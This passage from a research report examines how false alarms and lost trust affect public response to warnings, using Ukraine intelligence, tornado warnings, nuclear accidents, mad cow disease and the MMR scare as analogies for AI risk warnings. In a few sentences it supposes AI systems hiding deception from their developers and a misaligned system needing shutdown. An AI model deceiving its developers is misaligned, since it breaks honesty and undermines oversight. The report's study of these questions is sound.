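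Russia's deputy foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, had already asked members not to turn it "into a circus" by speculating about an invasion, according to the United Nations' *With Events Evolving Rapidly in Ukraine, Political Affairs Chief Calls for Diplomacy*.

Such precise predictions made the warning easy to discredit. American officials had suggested that the attack might come on January 20 and then on February 16, but no attack came on either date. Gustafson and colleagues compare the difficulty to crying wolf. An army already in position needs only a few hours' notice to attack, so even excellent intelligence may not reveal the day. Russia invaded a week after Blinken's speech. If Putin had waited until summer, the same intelligence would have seemed for months to be as wrong as the claims about Iraq's weapons.

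### What the disclosures achieved

The warnings about Ukraine did not stop the invasion. Blinken believed they had delayed it, and Jones also thinks they disrupted Russian plans and gained time. Confirming this would take evidence from inside the Russian government. Abdalla and her co-authors say that publishing intelligence can never be part of a strategy to deter an attack.

There is better evidence that the warning helped Ukraine and its supporters prepare. It strengthened the case in London and Washington for sending weapons, including the British anti-tank missiles that proved important in the first weeks. Governments worked out sanctions in advance. On February 22, American officials took 15 minutes to approve sharing an urgent warning with Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, who was in Washington. He says he learned which Russian units would attack, their targets and the order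 in which they would strike. He told Zelensky to prepare the country for war.

American officials complained that the allies' doubts had made NATO and the European Union slower to support Ukraine. The disagreement ended as soon as the invasion began, and most European governments backed Ukraine more strongly than Putin had expected. The published intelligence probably helped, because few people outside Russia accepted its excuses for the attack. But the sight of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv would have persuaded most doubters anyway.

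### Whether credibility recovered

In May 2022, Abdalla and colleagues wrote that the domestic reputation of American and British intelligence "has been restored" after Iraq. A year later, Chatham House said only that the accurate warning about Ukraine may have restored faith in the two countries' analysis. By 2024, three of the same scholars had softened their claim to "at least partially restored" when discussing the disclosures. None of these works measured trust before and after Russia's invasion, so their conclusions are informed opinion and don't show how many people changed their minds.

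Burns said allied leaders had told him that the credibility of American intelligence helped to unite them, but he was praising his own agency's work. Kahl, who had less reason to flatter the Americans, conceded in May 2023 that they and the British had been "a little more courageous" in their assessments and had got the timing right, after getting it wrong on previous occasions.

The recovery is more surprising because the officials who warned of the invasion also made a serious error in expecting Kyiv to fall within days. The United States reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Scott Berrier, who directed the US Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. Gustafson and his co-authors suggest that analysts may have overcorrected after the collapse of Kabul. Some critics think that governments would have sent more weapons sooner if they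 had rated Ukraine's chances higher. The error did little visible harm to the officials' reputation, probably because their main prediction had come true so publicly.

Some later disclosures put that reputation at risk. After the invasion, American officials released claims they held with only low or medium confidence, and one said that the intelligence did not have to be solid if releasing it pre-empted Putin. Abdalla and colleagues warned that such releases could turn the disclosure of intelligence into propaganda and use up the trust that accurate releases had earned.

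Nearly 19 years passed between the invasions of Iraq and Ukraine, and trust recovered only when the predicted invasion happened in full view. If the disclosures had persuaded Putin to withdraw, skeptics could have said that he had never meant to attack. They could similarly dismiss a warning about misaligned AI that led a developer to shut down a dangerous system in time, because the public would never see the harm it prevented.

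## Tornado warnings and the effect of false alarms

The warning about Ukraine became easier to doubt as dates passed without an invasion, but a single case can't show how much a false alarm usually reduces trust in the warner. There is far more data on tornado warnings. The US National Weather Service issued 23,717 of them between October 2007 and December 2017, and no tornado followed 72% of them, according to *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* (Cho and Kurdzo, 2019). Researchers can therefore compare places where warnings have usually been wrong with places where they have more often been right.

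The false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, occurs when people respond less to a warning because earlier ones proved false. People could stop listening to AI researchers for the same reason, even without a misuse disaster.

### Why fewer false alarms mean more missed tornadoes

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that aren't followed by the predicted event. Suppose forecasters watch 100 threatening storms, 10 of which will produce a tornado. They can't be sure which ones, so they issue a warning whenever the evidence of danger passes a threshold.

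| Threshold | Warnings issued | Tornado follows | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Tornadoes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 28 | 7 | 21 | 75% | 3 of 10 |
| Higher | 14 | 5 | 9 | 64% | 5 of 10 |

Raising the threshold prevents 12 false alarms, but two more tornadoes strike without warning. The forecasters require more evidence before issuing a warning, but their skill is unchanged. To reduce both kinds of error at once, they would need better radar or better science.

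These warnings are useful despite a false alarm ratio of 75%. Before the warning, each storm had a 10% chance of producing a tornado, and afterward the chance is 25%. People with a basement would be sensible to shelter there every time, even though three out of four trips would prove unnecessary.

*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) concludes that forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings in 2012, probably because of calls for fewer false alarms after the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri. Their skill stayed about the same. The share of tornadoes with advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to 53% in 2013 and was 50% in 2016, while the share with no warning rose from 21% in 2011 to 36% in 2016. Shorter warnings explain part of the decline. The false alarm ratio also fell, by roughly half as many percentage points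 as detection did. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025) found that the service had met its goal for false alarms in 9 of 12 years but had consistently missed its goals for detection and advance notice.

The best threshold for issuing a warning depends on how much harm a missed event and a false alarm each cause. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) made this calculation for volcanoes in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*. Mount Ontake in Japan erupted in 2014 and killed 63 people. The forecasting model they tested would have produced 40 false alarms there, but acting on its forecasts would still have cut losses by about 90%, because closing a hiking trail costs little. The calculation assumes that hikers would keep obeying closures after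 dozens of false alarms, and the tornado studies test that kind of assumption.

### Deaths and injuries where false alarms are common

If people ignore warnings in places where warnings are often false, tornadoes there should kill more people than similar tornadoes elsewhere. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested this on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other influences on casualties, such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. A rise of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held for every area and period used to calculate the ratio.

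Cho and Kurdzo found the same pattern in tornadoes from 1998 to 2017. Their regression is, in simplified form:

log(expected casualties) = 0.30 × log(people in the path) + 6.29 × log(wind energy) + 1.48 × share living in mobile homes + 0.58 × past false alarm ratio − 0.82 × (warning issued) + constant

The left side is a logarithm, so each term on the right multiplies the number of casualties. Issuing a warning multiplies casualties by e^−0.82, or 0.44, so there are about 55% fewer deaths and injuries. Raising the past false alarm ratio from 65% to 75% multiplies casualties by e^0.058, or 1.06, an increase of 6%.

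These estimates give a rough idea of how the higher threshold in the table would affect casualties. Cutting the false-alarm ratio from 75% to 64% would reduce casualties by about 6%. Leaving five tornadoes in ten without a warning, instead of three, would raise them by about 18%. The second figure is probably too high, because most of the extra tornadoes that forecasters missed after 2012 were weak. Simmons and Sutter thought that the service could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Simmons nevertheless saw merit in reducing false alarms when he discussed the higher threshold for The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

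Casualty figures measure the outcome that matters, but nobody recorded whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that could affect casualties. For example, Cho and Kurdzo found that false alarms are more common where radar resolution is coarser, and forecasters there may also be able to tell people less about where a tornado is heading.

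### What people say they did

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports on four online surveys, conducted in the summer of 2016, of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, the region with the most tornado deaths. Respondents said whether they had taken action after an alert, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies. The researchers then used ZIP codes to look up what share of tornado warnings in each person's county had proved false over the previous five years. Neither this actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking action.

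Most respondents had little idea how often warnings were false. On average, they rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the actual false alarm ratio in their counties averaged 87% to 88%. Their ratings did not correlate with the actual ratios. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been false.

People who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to report taking action, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. People who thought alerts were more accurate were also slightly more likely to report it. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice the false alarms and also take warnings seriously. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 44% agreed that false alarms made them more critical of future warnings,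 so some agreed with both. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, but no more anger. Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning.

An earlier survey reached a different conclusion about behavior. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, within a month of each event. These people also thought false alarms were rare, and in the main analysis their county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. But for every 10 percentage points higher the actual ratio was, the odds that they had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds that they had taken shelter rather than done nothing were about 39% lower. How common they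 believed false alarms to be made no measurable difference to what they did.

Trainor and his co-authors urge caution about this result. Only 11% of the households in their sample responded, and women, white people and people over 65 were overrepresented.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
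| Simmons and Sutter | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Cho and Kurdzo | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries combined | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported action in a recent event | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action in a recent event | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported action in a past event | No clear difference |
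| Lim and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action in a past event | Slightly more action |

Deaths and survey answers measure different things. Casualties depend on what people do in the path of a real tornado. Surveys miss the people who died, and survivors may remember acting more sensibly than they did. Someone who collected a flashlight and then watched the storm from the porch could truthfully tell Lim and his colleagues that they had taken action. People's expectations about how they would respond after a false alarm are even weaker evidence of what they will do.

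The two studies also conflict, and chance alone probably does not explain the difference. Trainor and colleagues estimated that the odds of action fall by 18% for every 10-point rise in the false alarm ratio, while the margins of error in the later surveys allow a fall of at most 6%. But the county ratios in the later study are rough. The average county had only about 13 warnings in five years, so one more tornado would have lowered its ratio by about 8 points, and that much noise can hide a real effect.

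Official records may not match a resident's experience either. Until October 2007, each warning covered at least one whole county, so even a correct warning was a false alarm for most people who heard it. Sutter and Erickson (2010), in *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, estimated that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. They expected smaller warning areas to save more than two-thirds of that time. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the telephone survey, 41% described it as a prediction that did not come true, and 35% as a warning given without good reason. A few people in the second group accused forecasters of lying.

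The actual ratio might affect people who don't know it because they form habits without keeping count. After several unnecessary trips to the basement, a person might go more slowly the next time. Alternatively, the ratio may reflect something else about a county, such as frequent weak storms that are hard to forecast and not very dangerous.

The casualty studies deserve the most weight because they measure real harm and their results agree, although their data overlap by seven years. They suggest that people respond less to warnings after a history of false alarms, but still respond. Cho and Kurdzo estimate that issuing a warning prevents far more casualties than a somewhat worse false-alarm record adds.

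### Adding a probability to the forecast

In an experiment, researchers can set the false alarm rate, so differences between places can't explain the result. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads. They paid a large penalty if they didn't salt the roads and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer gave them advice, and the share of false alarms differed between groups.

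Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. Warners are therefore unlikely to regain much trust by slightly reducing their false alarm rate. When the forecast included a probability, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

Stating a probability with a warning helps people judge whether a false alarm was a mistake. Suppose salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs $6,000. Salting is then worth the money whenever the chance of a freeze is above one in six. An adviser who recommends salting at a 20% chance is right to do so, but the advice will look incompetent because no freeze will follow on four nights out of five. If the adviser also gives the 20% figure, the town should expect that many false alarms.

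### Distrust, fatigue and habituation

People may stop responding to alarms because they have learned that the source is unreliable or because they are tired of burdensome precautions. They may also have stopped noticing the alarm, which psychologists call habituation. Only the loss of trust is a false-alarm effect in the strict sense, since fatigue, for example, could set in even if every warning were true.

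False alarms in Carnation, Washington, led to distrust without habituation. In July 2020 a siren and a recorded voice told residents that the dam upstream had failed, which would have sent a 30-foot wave toward them. The alarm was false, and seven more false alarms followed within four years. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She still noticed the siren, and left town every Wednesday to avoid hearing the weekly test.

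Monitors in intensive care units repeatedly sound false alarms, and the resulting "alarm fatigue" among nurses is closer to habituation, despite its name. Phone alerts can cause a similar problem. American authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to phones in the system's first decade, and a person who turns alerts off because of too many missing-person alerts may also miss a tornado warning.

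Repeated hurricane evacuations are a better test of fatigue, because leaving home is much more disruptive than spending half an hour in a basement. The evidence is mixed. Trainor and his co-authors cite a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter as finding no cry-wolf effect for hurricanes, but Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, cites reports of people who died in disasters because they had stopped evacuating after several false alarms. Researchers call this "evacuation fatigue", though Harvey points out that it might be a reasonable calculation. Each false alarm gives people a reason to think that the next order signals less danger, until leaving no longer seems worth the trouble. Counting the people who stayed home can't distinguish fatigue from this kind of reasoning.

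British officials relied on the idea of fatigue in March 2020. On March 9 the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, argued against imposing COVID-19 restrictions too early because people would get "fatigued" and find them hard to sustain. The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, made a similar argument three days later. On March 13 the government's scientific advisory group noted in its minutes that the evidence about quarantine was not strong but that the effect was intuitive. By March 16, 681 behavioral scientists had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence that "behavioural fatigue" existed. The government supplied none. Britain locked down on March 23, and the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson later estimated that locking down a week earlier would have saved 20,000 lives.

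Harvey, who had signed the letter, reviewed the research and concluded that behavioral fatigue is not a real phenomenon. In Hong Kong, people kept less distance from each other as the 2009 flu epidemic went on, but they had also become less worried about infection. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, some quarantined Canadians stayed in isolation past their release date.

But his definition of fatigue is narrow. He means something like the tiredness of a muscle, which goes away with rest, and he leaves out people who grow irritated with the rules or miss their friends, though they would also break the rules. He also wrote in 2020, when few people had lived under restrictions for a year. So his review is good evidence that officials had no sound basis for delay, but it does little to show that people never tire of precautions.

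### How AI warnings differ

Major warnings about misaligned AI are few, so most people have had little chance to get used to them. For the same reason, each one could affect the warner's reputation more. If 75 of 100 warnings have been false, another false one raises the share of false warnings only to 75.2%, but if three of four have been false, another raises it to 80%.

A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and the weather service can then record whether a tornado came. A warning that AI systems might one day deceive their developers has no expiry time, and even if it came true, the deception might stay hidden. Nobody can calculate a false alarm ratio for such warnings, which is one reason people can argue endlessly over whether AI companies have raised false alarms. The public would have to rely on impressions instead. Even for tornadoes, where a record existed, people's impressions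 of the false alarm rate had almost no relation to the actual rate. But people who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were less common. A misuse disaster that lowered trust in AI researchers might therefore lead people to remember the researchers' old, unresolved warnings as false.

People should also tolerate fewer false alarms when acting on a warning is more burdensome. If the false alarm ratio is 75%, a warning has a 25% chance of being true. That is enough to justify spending half an hour in a basement, but it would be too low for people who, as in the earlier worked example, support burdensome action against AI only when they think the danger is more than 30% likely.

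Lim told Nautilus that responses to tornado warnings where tornadoes are common may be a poor guide to how people would respond to an unprecedented danger such as a dam failure. The false ballistic missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 may be a closer comparison for AI. Officials took 38 minutes to correct it. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared for the next alert.

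If companies had called their products safe, a misuse disaster would be more like a tornado that forecasters missed than a false alarm. Nautilus describes an online experiment in which participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could pay for protection against extreme weather. Those who often received false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme weather bought more, whether or not they were warned, because they no longer believed forecasts of safety.

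A less encouraging survey by Ripberger and others, which Lim and colleagues cite, suggests that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less inclined to respond to its future warnings. The two results are compatible, since people whom a forecaster has failed to warn may take more precautions on their own while paying less attention to that forecaster's warnings.

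## Nuclear accidents and mad cow disease, where distrust led to stricter action

In the online forecasting experiment, people who had received forecasts that often missed extreme weather stopped believing forecasts of safety and bought more protection. Countries reacted similarly after nuclear accidents and mad cow disease. Officials had said reactors and beef were safe, the public stopped believing them, and governments imposed stricter rules. These cases are the strongest objection to the idea that a sudden loss of trust would leave society unresponsive to a later danger.

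### Why bad news has more effect than good news

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study of how people gain and lose trust. Researchers asked 103 college students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community. The students rated how strongly each of 45 possible news items would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Bad news, such as a cover-up or falsified safety records, often got the top rating, while good news, such as careful training of staff, seldom did. The only good news with a strong effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had the legal power to shut the plant down.

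Slovic gives several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident is a definite event that newspapers can report, unlike a day of safe operation. People also find bad news more believable. For instance, they have much more confidence in animal tests that find a chemical causes cancer than in tests that find it harmless. People who distrust an institution avoid it or put the worst interpretation on what it does, so they seldom learn anything that would change their minds. Because a warning is bad news, people are also more likely to believe it than a reassurance.

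The students were only predicting how they would react, and the effect has limits. In two surveys, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found that people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry affected how they took news about it. Someone who already trusts an industry can keep trusting it after hearing about an accident.

A fall in trust does not change the law by itself. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", sudden and rare harms that put an issue on the political agenda. The reference article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes them as opening a "window of opportunity" for new policy. For example, Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for 14 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez polluted the coast of Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed a law the next year. Birkland argues in *After Disaster* that the nuclear accident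 at Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarized. By this reasoning, politicians would respond more readily to an AI disaster that emptied people's bank accounts than to a transcript of an AI system misbehaving.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. That morning the state's lieutenant governor, relying on the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, told reporters that everything was under control. By the afternoon he was complaining that the company had given conflicting information. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people fled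 the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says that the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares more than 40 polls taken in the nine months after the accident. Majorities consistently accused Metropolitan Edison of concealing the danger. Opinion of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, was almost evenly divided. Before the accident, supporters of building more nuclear plants had led opponents by 26 percentage points. The lead fell to 1 point, recovered to 19 by August, disappeared again when a presidential commission published its findings in October, and stood at 12 in January 1980.

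Beliefs about safety hardly changed. The share of Americans who thought nuclear plants were "not so safe" was only 2 points higher a week after the accident than six months earlier. Many people apparently distrusted the company without concluding that reactors in general were more dangerous than they had thought. They still wanted stricter rules. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, while fewer than one in four wanted to close every plant, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. In *Risk cognition and the public*, a study of residents within 50 miles of the plant between 1979 and 1982, most respondents thought trust in government and utilities was still eroding, but they wanted nuclear plants to keep running with better safeguards.

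The antinuclear movement, which had warned about nuclear power, gained little sympathy. Three months after the accident, sympathy for it was 4 points higher than a year earlier. The share of people who were neutral had fallen by 9 points, which suggests some polarization.

Regulators and the industry did change after Three Mile Island. *Attitudes and Practices*, by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, concluded that years without harm to the public had turned a belief that plants were safe enough into "a conviction". Engineers had studied the rupture of huge pipes and paid much less attention to combinations of small failures like the one behind this accident. The NRC rewrote its requirements for operator training and emergency planning and tightened its oversight. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*,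 the companies set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within nine months. Birkland probably describes less change because he was interested in Congress. The NRC already had the power to act without waiting for politicians to agree.

Orders for new American reactors had almost stopped before the accident in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and costs were rising. No utility ordered another reactor for decades afterward, and the accident often gets the blame for ending construction. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a firm that specializes in polling on nuclear energy, finds that support for new plants took three years to drop, by which time the 1979 energy crisis was over and people saw no need for them. This fits the earlier polls, in which support fell sharply at first and then partly recovered.

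### Chernobyl and Fukushima

In February 1986 Ukraine's energy minister told the magazine *Soviet Life* that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years. On April 26 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. The authorities waited 36 hours before ordering the evacuation of the nearby city of Pripyat, and they had schoolchildren march in Kyiv's May Day parade, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Chernobyl and the price of nuclear hubris*. They publicly admitted the accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. In *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons of the Chernobyl Disaster?*, Lyman (2026) lists bad design, poor safety analysis and weak oversight among the causes, but ranks secrecy above them all.

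Countries reacted very differently to Chernobyl. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. West Germany created a federal environment ministry within weeks of the accident, while France went on building reactors. In the United States, according to Bisconti Research, confidence in the safety of nuclear plants rose, perhaps because Americans learned that their reactors had the strong containment buildings that Chernobyl lacked. Reactions to Three Mile Island had also varied by country. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that opposition to nuclear power grew in Canada and Sweden, changed little in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, although only 13% of the French thought their country was immune from such an accident.

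Japan's nuclear industry and government had for decades promoted what critics called a "safety myth", the belief that a severe accident could not happen there. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. Investigators appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. The company avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, and in 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use it. Japan replaced its discredited regulator in 2012 and set stricter standards. No reactor ran in the country for almost two years from September 2013.

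Germany's exit from nuclear power is the best-known political result of Fukushima. Public opposition after the accident did lead the government to shut down all its nuclear plants, as the Oxford professor Ngaire Woods wrote in The Manila Times in 2026, but Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, under a coalition that included the Greens. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, against strong protests. Days after the tsunami she suspended the extension and had the oldest reactors shut, and in June 2011 parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. Fukushima therefore restored a policy that already had a draft timetable and the support of a party and a movement. Distrust was probably not the main cause either, since Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk.

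### Mad cow disease

Britain's mad cow disease is a clearer case of failed reassurance. Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In 1989 a government working party judged it most unlikely to harm people, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the caveat. In May 1990, after a pet cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beef burger in front of television cameras. That year the microbiologist Richard Lacey called for the slaughter of infected herds, and a parliamentary committee suggested he had lost touch with the real world.

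On March 20, 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. Beef sales collapsed. A week later the European Union banned British beef exports worldwide, and the government began a program that destroyed millions of older cattle.

An inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. It found that ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote, but played down the uncertainty because they were so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake and said the public felt betrayed when the truth came out. It also found that the reassurance had made the danger worse. The government had banned the riskiest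 cattle organs from human food in 1989, but the slaughterhouse workers and inspectors who had to enforce the ban did not know how important it might be, and some were careless. In 2000, Britain gave responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, separate from the ministry that represented farmers.

### Genetically modified food and the MMR vaccine

The distrust appears to have spread to genetically modified (GM) food, which is unrelated to BSE. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1999, and European governments stopped approving new GM crops for about five years. In focus groups in five European countries, Claire Marris and colleagues (2001) found that people discussing GM food often brought up BSE as an example of how governments and companies normally behave, so official assurances that GM food was safe reminded them of those about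 beef.

The timing fits less well. A clearly labeled purée made from GM tomatoes went on sale in Britain in February 1996 and kept selling well for two years after Dorrell's announcement. Sales fell only after a scientist said on television in August 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats. BSE may have made people more willing to believe him without turning them against GM food by itself. Americans turned against GM food too, even without a comparable scandal. Woods reports that the share who thought it safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe.

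The same distrust also worked against a true reassurance during the scare over the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. In February 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield published a study of 12 children in the *Lancet*, a medical journal, suggesting that the vaccine might be linked to autism. The government said the vaccine was safe, and large studies soon confirmed this, but many parents remembered similar assurances about beef. When Prime Minister Tony Blair declined in 2001 to say whether his baby son had received the vaccine, newspapers took his silence as a sign of doubt. Vaccination of two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, and measles outbreaks followed. The *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, after investigators found that Wakefield had misreported how he selected and treated the children.

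In all these cases, the people who lost the public's trust had been saying that something was safe. As in the earlier worked example, distrusting such people only removes their reassurance, so any rise in fear has to come from somewhere else, such as a visible accident, a campaigner or a doctor with a frightening theory. Distrust also makes the public more willing to believe warnings whether or not the danger exists. This happened with both BSE and the MMR vaccine, although only the danger from BSE was real.

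### Whether the response fit the danger and lasted

Stricter action was not always proportionate. Three Mile Island had no detectable health effects, but it revealed failings that could have caused a much worse accident, so the new training rules were easy to justify. Germany's exit from nuclear power is harder to defend on safety grounds. Its power companies burned more coal and gas to replace the lost nuclear output, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. By comparison, Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, though more than 2,000 people died from the strain of the evacuation and its aftermath.

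The strictest action against BSE came only after the public's trust in 1990 had turned to anger in 1996, too late to do most of the good it could have done. The number of sick cattle had peaked in 1992, and most of the people who caught the human form had probably eaten infected meat before the 1989 ban on cattle organs. The human form killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than Lacey had feared and far below the upper estimates of more than 100,000 that some scientists still considered possible in 2000. An earlier and better-enforced ban on the organs would have been cheaper and saved more lives.

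Public fear often faded. Forty years after Three Mile Island, Gallup found Americans split 49% to 49% on nuclear energy. The Revelator cites a later Gallup poll with 61% in favor, but objects that the question did not mention past accidents. In Bisconti Research's *May 2021 National Public Opinion Survey* (2021), the share of Americans who gave nuclear plants a high safety rating rose from 47% in 2020 to 57% in 2021, the first significant improvement since Fukushima. Japan had restarted 14 reactors by early 2025. British beef sales recovered within a few years, and measles vaccination had returned to about 92% by 2013, before slipping again.

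New institutions lasted longer than public fear. The nuclear industry's safety institute and the Food Standards Agency still exist, as do many of the rules from 1979. These safeguards can still weaken. Lyman argued in April 2026 that the United States was abandoning the lessons of Chernobyl. A disaster is therefore more likely to help prevent a danger ten years away if it leads to a permanent inspection body than if it only frightens people.

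### AI companies as warners and reassurers

AI industry leaders often compare a worst-case AI disaster to Chernobyl. *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* (Tangermann) cites a report by *The Economist* that they fear a catastrophe would turn the public against the technology. It also quotes the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who thinks AI could be abandoned as airships were after the Hindenburg burned in 1937. In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, warned that a Chernobyl-style AI catastrophe was only a matter of time (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*).

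Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms have privately worked through scenarios for a public revolt after an AI disaster, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The executives see no chance of regulation before a disaster, but they want to influence the laws that politicians consider afterward, during what Birkland calls a window of opportunity.

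Their fear is nearly the opposite of the one this report examines. They expect the public to believe too readily that AI is dangerous and to demand harsh rules. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, similarly warned that one large AI disaster could undermine trust and stall innovation, as it thinks happened with nuclear power. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell says some AI executives privately consider a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it might finally make governments regulate, according to Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, takes the accident as a sign that the public can successfully demand regulation. It suggests that campaigners prepare beforehand, perhaps with realistic fiction about AI. *The China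 Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before Three Mile Island.

All these predictions treat AI companies as reassurers, like Metropolitan Edison, but the companies also issue warnings. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Chris Lehane had asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric. Five months later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The nuclear cases suggest that if criminals used an OpenAI product to cause a disaster, people would stop believing the company's claims about safeguards. The cases offer little evidence about whether people would still believe Pachocki, because the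 nuclear companies had no record of public warnings.

Dorrell's announcement about BSE is the nearest thing to a test. After years of calling beef safe, the government said that beef had probably killed people, and the public believed it at once. Ministers had no obvious reason to invent a story that ruined British farmers and embarrassed themselves. A warning from an AI company could be as persuasive if the company plainly gave something up, for example by withdrawing a profitable product. But people may suspect an AI company of wanting publicity or rules that would hurt its competitors, a suspicion British ministers never faced over beef.

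## What AI-made disinformation and fraud have done to trust so far

No AI disaster has yet shaken the public as mad cow disease did, but propagandists and thieves have been misusing AI for years. If misuse readily produced general distrust, we should see some by now. The clearest effect so far is that people can easily be led to doubt individual videos or documents that are genuine. There is much less evidence that people have stopped believing experts or given up on finding out what is true.

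### Romania's annulled election

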